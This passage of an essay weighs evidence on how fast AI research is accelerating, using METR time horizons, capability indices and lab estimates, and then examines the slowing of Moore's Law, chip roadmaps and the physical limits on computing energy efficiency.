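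Suppose one test has a difficulty of 150 and another has a difficulty of 170, with a equal to 0.1 for both. A model at 150 on the index scores 50% on the first test and 12% on the second. A model at 164 scores 80% and 35%. The gain on the index is 14 points whichever test is used, but the score rises by 30 percentage points on the first test and 23 on the second.

Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Forecasters have noticed that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own results.

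The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. A point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale only if the formula is right. If points near the top represented smaller improvements than points near the bottom, steady progress would look like acceleration. The index's steady relation to time horizons is somewhat reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

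### AI's share of AI research

A more direct sign would be AI doing much of the research that produces the next AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning.

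People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent.

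The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, on the company's own version of the ECI, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

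METR itself lists reasons for doubt, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the scores and finds that they fit quite well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change.

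Outsiders would have struggled to confirm the speed-up. Zvi points out that the scores of public models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The case against that reading depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had already reported a factor of 1.7 in its technical document on Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Yudkowsky's point about the people who know most applies here, because Anthropic's staff had evidence of a change that the public could not see.

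### Tests and real work

The writer Ramez Naam calculates from internal figures published by Google and OpenAI that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Models' ECI scores imply horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. METR expected some gap, because an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people it timed. But the gap Naam finds is much larger than that, and he thinks it is growing.

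If the 33-fold gap stays constant, performance on real work would reach the level of today's test results in about 18 months at METR's pace, because the gap is only about five doublings. If the gap is growing, the charts overstate the speed of progress as well as its current level.

OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check. They are enough to estimate both horizons if we assume that tasks of two to four hours typically take 2.8 hours, that tasks of four to eight hours typically take 5.7 hours, and that success falls with task length as in METR's formula.

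| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changes, as Naam argues, but the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 50% horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured, close to the tenfold gap METR had expected. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

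These estimates are rough because they extend a curve well beyond the two ranges of task length they are based on. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates would understate the improvement if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right about reliability but understates how much more AI can sometimes do.

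An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to someone who can quickly check its work, but reliability matters much more if AI is to do research without supervision. In April and May 2025, people online extrapolated METR's chart and predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take a person over an hour. Marcus ridiculed this prediction in *The latest AI scaling graph*. OpenAI's success rate of 23% in March 2026 suggests that he was right about it, though the rate doubled in the next seven months.

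Small error rates also add up over a long job. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of steps completes five steps without an error 86% of the time (0.97^5) and twenty steps only 54% of the time.

This calculation probably understates how reliable models are in research, because an agent can test its code and correct mistakes before they accumulate. But checking is harder where no test exists. OpenAI's researchers still report finding serious mistakes in work that seemed finished, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

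### The missing economic effects

The public would notice growth and job losses, which Hanania finds missing, more easily than test scores. Mouthy Infidel, a critic, replied to him by pointing to the exponential growth of time horizons, the ECI and other measures. Hanania answered in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* with Naam's chart, and said that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators to the opinions of industry insiders.

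A missing effect counts against a forecast only if the forecast implied the effect would have appeared by now. Most forecasters, including many who expected AI to improve fast, expected no large effect this early. Firms need time to reorganise their work, and an agent that succeeds half the time still needs a person to check it. Not all market indicators favour Hanania, either. The very large Anthropic share sale that Newsroom America mentions suggests investors expect AI to earn a great deal.

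Hanania's argument will be stronger if time horizons reach weeks or months and output and employment still hardly change. But faster economic growth would be a poor warning sign, because AGI could exist before firms used it widely enough to affect national statistics.

### Could people agree on a sign in advance?

Forecasters can try to avoid such disputes by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, and the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%.

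The two groups therefore nearly agreed on what this sign would mean, which a reader of Yudkowsky's essay would not expect. But neither group thought the sign would make a threefold speed-up likely, and they still disagreed about the consequences. The median expert gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a chance of more than 18%. The median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%, and the gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold speed-up. With only 18 participants, the study is suggestive at best.

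The sign may come soon. At METR's latest rate, the 50% time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months. Doing better than people on open-ended research is a harder test, however, because such projects have no answer that a computer can check.

Anthropic tried something similar with its own research, using a numerical threshold, but whether it had reached the threshold was still open to dispute. Rodriguez explains that the threshold was the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR's best estimate for October was almost exactly at the threshold, with a plausible range from well below to well above it. Ajeya Cotra, who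 works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

Yudkowsky was therefore largely right that the evidence would be visible without being decisive. Anyone could see test scores and time horizons rising quickly, and people mainly disputed what they implied for ordinary work. Anthropic had published estimates of its own speed-up before METR's report, but critics could not check the most important evidence even after that report came out. Yudkowsky also expected embarrassment to keep people from saying that AGI was near until very late, but it has not stopped them. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Most people who worry about such risks still think the worst of them are a few years away.

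## Is Moore's Law still on track?

In arguing that AI will stall, Holloway assumes that Moore's Law has driven most of AI's progress and is close to its end. Chipmakers still fit more transistors onto each generation of chips, but the pace has slowed. Making transistors smaller also used to make them much faster and cheaper, but those benefits have shrunk a great deal.

### What Moore predicted

Moore's Law began as a forecast about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding more spreads the cost of the package over more components, but it also makes a defect more likely to ruin the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor,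 expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He had extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. Together these explain a factor of 640, so the remaining factor of about 100 must have come from designs that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought better design could add at most another factor of four. Without the design improvements, the number of components would have doubled every 1.7 years since 1959 (640 is about 2^9.3, over 16 years). He predicted that it would double about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

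Carver Mead of Caltech first called the trend a law, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*. People often quote a doubling time of 18 months, but the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* notes that Moore insisted he never said this.

"Moore's Law" now refers to at least four trends. The number of transistors on a chip can grow because the transistors shrink or the chip gets bigger. Density (transistors per square millimetre) grows only if transistors shrink, waste less space or are stacked. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer (the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips) divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it falls only if density grows faster than wafer cost. Speed depends on how many times a second each transistor can switch. For decades all four improved together, so people had little need to tell them apart.

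### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed why smaller transistors could also be faster without making the chip hotter. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the formula for the heat that each square millimetre of a chip produces:

power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance is the amount of charge that a transistor and its wiring take up for each volt. Suppose that engineers make every dimension smaller by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. Each transistor then covers 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. Its wires are shorter, so the capacitance falls by k. The transistor also switches k times as fast. The power per area becomes

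k² × (1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1

times what it was, which means that it does not change. For a single transistor, the power falls by k².

Each generation typically had a k of about 1.4, which doubled the density. A chip of the same size could therefore do about 2.7 (k³) times as much work with the same power. Chips still became hotter, because designers raised the frequency faster than Dennard's rule allowed. By the early 2000s the fastest processors used close to 130 watts, about the most that air can cool.

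### Why voltage stopped falling

The rule broke down because transistors leak. A transistor that is off holds back electrons with an energy barrier, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. The height of the barrier depends on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. According to the National Research Council's report *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold falls by 100 millivolts.

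Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was negligible. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would increase leakage 100,000 times. Leakage began to limit designs at the 130 nm generation, and by 90 nm it was a noticeable part of a chip's power use. Engineers then almost stopped lowering the threshold. They could not lower the supply voltage much further either, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply voltage is only a little above its threshold. The operating voltage has since stayed near 0.7 volts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*.

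The table shows what happens to the same shrink when the voltage stays fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls by k | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | k² times as many | k² times as many |
| Capacitance per transistor | Falls by k | Falls by k |
| Frequency | Rises by k | Rises by k |
| Power per transistor | Falls by k² | Unchanged |
| Power per area | Unchanged | Rises by k² |

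With k at 1.4, heat per unit area now doubles with each generation. If the chip cannot get any hotter, only half of it can run at the higher speed, so it does 1.4 times as much work as the previous generation instead of 2.7 times. Designers have mostly stopped raising the frequency. Desktop processors ran at nearly 4 GHz in 2004, and the fastest now run at about 6 GHz.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, because making a single processor more elaborate had become wasteful. Intel's Pentium 4 would be about six times as fast as its much older i486 if both used the same manufacturing technology, but it would need 23 times the power. Doubling the transistors in one processor made it only about 50% faster, while adding a second processor can double the output. That gain depends on whether programmers can divide the work into parts that run at the same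 time. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is work that divides very well.

### Density and cost today

The names of chip generations no longer describe any measurement. On a "2 nm" chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nm apart and the closest wires are 22 nm apart, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). Calculating density requires figures like these or transistor counts.

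Logic density grew by 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling about every 20 months, according to Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*. Density has kept rising since then, but more slowly, so Mujtaba goes too far in saying there has been no significant scaling. In 2010 Nvidia sold a graphics chip with about 3 billion transistors on 529 mm² of silicon. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two chips of roughly 800 mm² each that work as one. Density therefore rose from about 5.7 million to 130 million transistors per mm², doubling about every three years. The total number of transistors doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's rate, but only because Nvidia used three times as much silicon.

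The latest step was much smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says that moving from an improved version of its 3 nm process to its 2 nm process (N2) makes chips 10–15% faster at the same power, or cuts their power use by 25–30% at the same speed. It also makes them about 15% denser on a typical mix of circuits. It would take five such steps to double the density (1.15^5 is about 2), which a single generation used to achieve.

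TSMC's next full generation, A14, should enter production in 2028. It should run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed, according to *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A13, a variant planned for 2029, takes up 6% less area than A14.

The memory built into processors, called SRAM, has improved even less. It stores each bit in a cell, usually made of six transistors. Mujtaba gives the cell's area in the 7 nm generation of 2018 as 0.023–0.025 square micrometres. Five years later, TSMC's main 3 nm process used cells of 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in its 5 nm process. If cells had halved in area every two years, they would have shrunk to about 0.004 square micrometres by then. N2 made memory somewhat denser again, but left it far less dense than that rate would have.

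Cost is harder to establish, because TSMC does not publish its prices. Press reports have put a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. If these figures are right, and the same share of chips works, the price of a transistor changed by a factor of

1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30,

a rise of 30%. If the price of a wafer rose by only 15%, a transistor costs the same as before. For its price to halve, TSMC would have had to sell the new wafers for about $11,500. So the exact price of a wafer hardly matters for the conclusion that transistors have stopped getting rapidly cheaper. imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* agrees that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper ones. (imec is a Belgian research centre that develops future manufacturing methods with the large chip companies.) Buyers can still save money on electricity, which matters in a data centre where chips run day and night.

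### How engineers plan to continue

Some of the coming changes aim to control leakage. For most of the 2010s, the current in advanced transistors flowed through a thin vertical fin of silicon, and the gate that switched the current wrapped around three sides of the fin. In N2, the current flows through a stack of flat sheets, and the gate wraps around all sides of each sheet. These gate-all-around nanosheets leak less, and designers can make them wide for speed or narrow to save power.

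Another change is to deliver power through the back of the chip. In most chips, power enters from the same side as the signals and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors. Some power is lost on the way, and the power lines take up space that signal wires could use. Back-side delivery reduces both problems. TSMC planned to have its first process with this feature, A16, ready for production in the second half of 2026.

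Chipmakers also need to print finer patterns. The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces the smallest detail from 13 nm to about

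13 × 0.33 / 0.55 = 7.8 nm.

Intel accepted the first commercial machine of this high-NA type in December 2025. imec reports that its joint laboratory with ASML has shown the machines can support the A10 generation, expected in about 2030.

Chiplets reduce the cost of defects. Suppose a factory's wafers average one defect per 10 cm², and any defect ruins the chip it falls on. About 45% of 8 cm² chips will work (e^−0.8), but about 82% of 2 cm² chips will (e^−0.2). A company can make the small chips, test them, and join four good ones in a package. It can also use an older, cheaper process for parts such as SRAM that would gain little from a new one. Moore foresaw this in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove "more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions", each in its own package.

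The largest change is to stack transistors. Logic circuits use two complementary kinds, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. Intel's experiments suggest stacking them would make logic circuits 30–50% smaller.

CFETs are still far from mass production. In 2026 imec improved the connections to the lower transistors in its test devices (*CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*). The lower transistors carried five times as much current, and the share that worked rose from 45% to 85%. TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, but a commercial chip has billions and can tolerate almost no failures.

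Stacking whole layers of circuits is further along. Huawei introduced a method for this in May 2026, and its Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor has 238 million transistors per mm², 53.5% more than before, according to the Chinese news report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (凤凰网, 2026).

### imec's roadmap

imec publishes a roadmap of future generations, which TSMC, Intel, Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and ASML helped to prepare. After N2, the names switch to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 follows N2 and A10 corresponds to "1 nm". On its own website, imec gives an order but no years. It expects nanosheets to last until A10 and CFETs to arrive most likely at A7 and continue to at least A3.

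Press accounts of imec's 2026 presentations disagree on the years. The earlier dates below come from Always Be Curious and Shilov's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026), and the later ones come from Mujtaba.

| Generation | Earlier dates | Later dates | Expected transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 2025 | Nanosheet |
| A14 | 2028 | 2028 | Nanosheet |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 2031 | Nanosheet |
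| A7 | 2033 | 2034 | CFET or nanosheet |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 2036–37 | CFET |
| A3 | 2038 | 2040 | CFET |
| A2 | About 2041 | 2043 | CFET with atom-thin channels |

Mujtaba explains that the later dates mark the end of development, not the start of production. This makes the disagreement worse, because a factory cannot produce A3 chips in 2038 if engineers finish developing the process in 2040.

In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said CFETs would not be used commercially until the 0.5 nm generation (A5) in 2036. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes this as a three-year delay. But the roadmap already had A5 in 2035–36, so the change is to the generation expected to use CFETs first. A7 would then have to use nanosheets, an option imec had left open.

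The roadmap also gives the sizes of standard logic cells, the small blocks from which designers build circuits, and these show how fast density should grow. A cell's width depends on the distance between gates, which falls from 48 nm at N2 to 42 nm at A10, stays there through A5, and reaches 39 nm at A3. Its height falls from about 132 nm to 50 nm. Density therefore grows by a factor of roughly

(48 × 132) / (39 × 50) = 3.2

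between 2026 and 2038. That is 1.7 doublings in 12 years, or one every seven years. With Mujtaba's dates, it is one nearly every nine years. A doubling every two years would multiply density by 64 in those 12 years.

This calculation includes the benefit of CFETs, but not of stacking several complete layers of logic, which imec also plans. Two layers would double the final density and shorten the doubling time to about four and a half years. They would not halve the cost of a transistor, because the factory has to make both layers and then join them.

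### Earlier predictions of the end

People have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's Law many times. In *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics* (1971), Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead estimated that transistors could become at most about ten times shorter than the smallest of the time, and that a silicon chip could hold at most 10 million to 100 million of them per cm². Transistors have since shrunk much further, and Nvidia's Blackwell has about 13 billion per cm².

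The semiconductor industry complained in its roadmap that people had announced the end of Moore's Law every five to ten years since the 1980s. *Looking to the Future*, which quotes the roadmap, says the law had survived by "morphing from one scaling method to another". Moore's 1975 analysis fits this description, as does the move to several processors after voltage stopped falling.

The 2015 edition of the same industry roadmap made such a forecast, predicting that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical by 2021, although manufacturers could probably still raise density by stacking them (Physics Today, *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, 2016). Companies kept shrinking transistors after 2021, but imec now expects the distance between gates to stop falling around 2030 and stacking to take over a few years later. The roadmap's forecast may therefore be right about what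 happens but about ten years too early.

The industry's more recent forecasts have instead been too optimistic. In 2020 imec expected density to keep roughly to Moore's Law for another eight to ten years, but N2's gain of 15% is far below that pace. imec's date for A3 moved from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*. The 0.2 nm generation is now due in about 2041, whereas an earlier roadmap described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* placed it in 2039. The many failed predictions of the end of Moore's Law are a good reason to doubt that progress will suddenly stop, but they are little guide to how fast it will be.

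### Does the slower pace deserve the name?

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's Law dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, held the opposite view, according to doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*. They were mostly talking about different trends. Huang was defending the high prices of new graphics cards and pointed out that wafers had become much more expensive. Gelsinger was talking about the number of transistors in a package, which he expected to grow from 100 billion to a trillion by 2030, a doubling every 2.4 years.

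Each company's position also suited its interests. Nvidia had prices to justify, and it sells design improvements, which matter more when progress in manufacturing slows. Intel was trying to win customers for its factories. Its head of manufacturing had already argued in *Moore's Law* (Holt 2016) that the law had a path forward. But by the end of 2023, Gelsinger himself put the doubling time closer to three years.

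Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's Law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Nvidia's processors come close to that rate, but not with a minimal rise in cost, since they use far more silicon. imec's roadmap falls well short of that rate on transistor density, even if all its dates hold. A doubling every seven years is still exponential growth, but calling it Moore's Law hides how much slower it is than a doubling every two years.

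Moore's original measure, the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, is stricter still. If a transistor costs more in N2 than in the previous generation, that number has stopped growing, at least until N2 becomes cheaper to make. Holloway is therefore largely right that transistors are no longer getting much cheaper. But AI developers pay for computation, and its price also depends on how much computation designers can get from each transistor.

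## How close are chips to the limits set by physics?

Engineers already have to design around physical limits specific to silicon transistors, but most of the limits that apply to every kind of computer are much further away. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026), introducing an analysis by Volkan Gurses, says the easy gains from halving the size of transistors have stalled, but the laws of physics leave plenty of room for improvement. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the analysis, lists several trends that have slowed or ended, including Moore's Law and the growth in computation per joule. These trends describe what engineers have achieved rather than laws of nature.

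### Limits on silicon transistors

An electron behaves partly like a wave, so it has a small chance of passing through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Physicists call this tunnelling. The chance depends on the barrier's thickness, d:

chance of tunnelling ∝ e^(−2κd),

where κ depends mainly on the barrier's height. For silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator between a transistor's gate and the silicon below it, κ is about 6 per nanometre. Making the layer 0.2 nm thinner, roughly the width of one atom, therefore multiplies the leakage by e^2.4, or about 11. The insulating layers in the most advanced transistors are only four or five atomic layers thick, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

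If a transistor's gate is too short, electrons can also tunnel through the channel it is supposed to block. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.5 to 3 nm for the smallest workable gate. (CMOS is the standard chip technology.) A whole transistor is usually about five times as wide as its gate, so it could shrink to between 2.5 and 15 nm. Neighbouring gates are now 48 nm apart. If both dimensions shrank in proportion, density could still grow by a factor of 10 to 370, or about 3.4 to 8.5 doublings. At the pace of imec's roadmap, one doubling every seven years, that would take 24 to 60 years. But imec expects gates to stay about 40 nm apart through most of the 2030s, so its engineers evidently think other problems will stop the shrinking first.

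One of those problems is voltage. The share of electrons with enough heat to leak over a transistor's barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and to cut the current tenfold, the voltage on the gate has to change by at least

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 × 2.30 = 60 millivolts

at 300 kelvin (27°C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Smaller transistors do not lower this figure. A switch that passes 100,000 times less current when off than when on therefore needs at least 300 millivolts.

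Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a circuit could work at 36 millivolts, but its on and off currents would then differ only by a factor of four (10^(36/60)). One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that a real circuit uses the least energy near 0.2 volts, because at lower voltages it runs more slowly and so leaks current for longer. Another argues that practical chips need 0.5 volts. The energy a switch uses grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve it, while going to 0.2 volts would cut it to about a twelfth.

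Small transistors also differ more from one another. Manufacturers add foreign atoms to silicon to control how it conducts, and the atoms land at random. The number in a region is typically off by the square root of the intended number, so a region that should contain 10,000 will be off by 100, or 1%, while one that should contain 100 will be off by 10, or 10%. Modern designs avoid much of this variation by leaving the channel nearly pure, but the width of a channel two dozen atoms across still changes by 4% if it gains or loses one row.

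Most of the difficulty in getting near the voltage floor comes from the worst transistors on a chip. If the voltage at which transistors turn on has a standard deviation of 20 millivolts, the most extreme of 100 billion transistors should be almost seven standard deviations from the average, or about 134 millivolts. Designers have to allow for such outliers or work around them.

Wires have become as much of a problem as transistors. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre. Below about 40 nm, copper's resistance rises even more because electrons start to scatter off the wire's surfaces, and at about a dozen nanometres it soars, as Daily Maverick reports. The wires' capacitance per centimetre, which determines how much energy a signal needs, has not fallen since at least 2007. Moving data can therefore take more energy than calculating with it. By Ho and colleagues'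 rough figures, an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), sending a single bit across the chip takes 600, and fetching one from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000.

Nearly all this energy turns into heat that the cooling system has to carry away. Nvidia's H100 processor, released in 2022, produces 700 watts from 814 mm² of silicon, or 0.86 watts per mm². Its Blackwell Ultra produces 1,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, but from about twice as much silicon, so the heat per mm² has hardly changed. For Rubin, its newest AI processor, Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts and cools the system entirely with liquid. Stacking layers of transistors, as chipmakers plan to do, adds heat without adding surface area. Spreading the transistors out also has a drawback, because signals then have further to go,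 and even light travels only 16 cm during one tick of the H100's clock.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum that applies to every computer that erases information. A bit can be 0 or 1, but after someone erases it, it is always 0. Physics does not let two different states merge into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Their entropy rises by at least k ln 2 for each bit, which at 300 kelvin means heat of at least

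kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia rates Rubin at up to 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. At 1,800 watts, each operation takes

1,800 / (3.5 × 10^16) = 5.1 × 10^−14 joules,

or 51 femtojoules. That is 18 million times the Landauer limit. For a whole 100-megawatt data centre full of these processors, Nvidia's figures work out at 71 femtojoules.

The factor of 18 million greatly overstates the room for improvement, because it compares a whole calculation with the erasure of one bit. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three possible inputs, so the gate has lost information. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, or about 300 transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000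 transistors per operation, depending on how many are idle and how much control circuitry it needs. If each operation erases 300 bits, the gap shrinks from 18 million to 60,000.

The need for reliability narrows the gap further. If a barrier of only kT ln 2 protected a bit, heat would flip it about half the time. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A chip with 100 billion transistors, a tenth of which switch two billion times a second, makes about 6 × 10^26 switches a year. Limiting it to one error a year requires an E of about 62 kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 100 kT. An operation with 300 switches at 100 kT each takes 1.2 × 10^−16 joules, and Rubin uses only about 400 times that.

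Published estimates of the gap between chips and physical limits differ enormously because they compare different things. *Media Monitor* gives a gap of less than six orders of magnitude, which agrees with the factor of 10^3 to 10^6 per switch in *Photons = Tokens* (2026). The same paper also gives a gap of 10^19 to 10^20 for producing a whole token (a word or piece of a word) with a language model. Producing a token takes about 10^12 FLOP, so this larger figure is of very little use for judging how much better chips could get.

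### A model of how efficient CMOS can become

Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of how far conventional chips can go. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of switches per FLOP (with one wire charged per switch), C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. They left out leakage after calculating that it should stay small. A chip the size of the H100 would leak about 520 watts with an older type of transistor, but only about 0.01 watts with the fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s.

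| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm (now about 2) |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm (now about 240) |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts (now about 0.7) |

When every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use a little over 5 × 10^−17 joules. The researchers then drew random values from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, which they calculate is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

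Rubin is still far from this limit. On 16-bit numbers it performs 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is 1.6 times the H100's figure but still about 130 times below the model's limit. On 4-bit numbers it is about 240 times below the limit. The gap is larger for 4-bit numbers because the model assumes that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while on Rubin it takes about a ninth.

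The estimate is optimistic in some ways, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out the movement of data to and from memory, which uses much more energy. But it also excludes optical and analogue computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that calculate inside their memory, any of which might do better.

No later estimate clearly replaces this one. *Predictive first-principles simulations* sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for devices that would succeed digital CMOS, which is 100 to 10,000 times below its figure for today's AI systems. Rubin's 51 femtojoules is within the target range but doesn't show that the target has been met, because it is a peak figure for 4-bit arithmetic, whereas the paper's figure for today's systems includes memory and the movement of data.

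### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to a computer that loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that can be reversed. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the gate keeps those two bits, it loses no information. After the calculation, the computer copies the answer and runs the steps in reverse to clear its memory. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that, in principle, a calculation done this way need not release any heat.

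To save energy in practice, a chip must also change its voltages gradually and recover the charge. An ordinary chip switches abruptly and discards the charge. With gradual switching, halving the speed roughly halves the energy per operation, so the chip needs a quarter of the power. Two of these slower chips do the work of one fast chip with half the power, as the start-up Vaire Computing explained to FirstPrinciples, but the customer has to buy twice as many chips.

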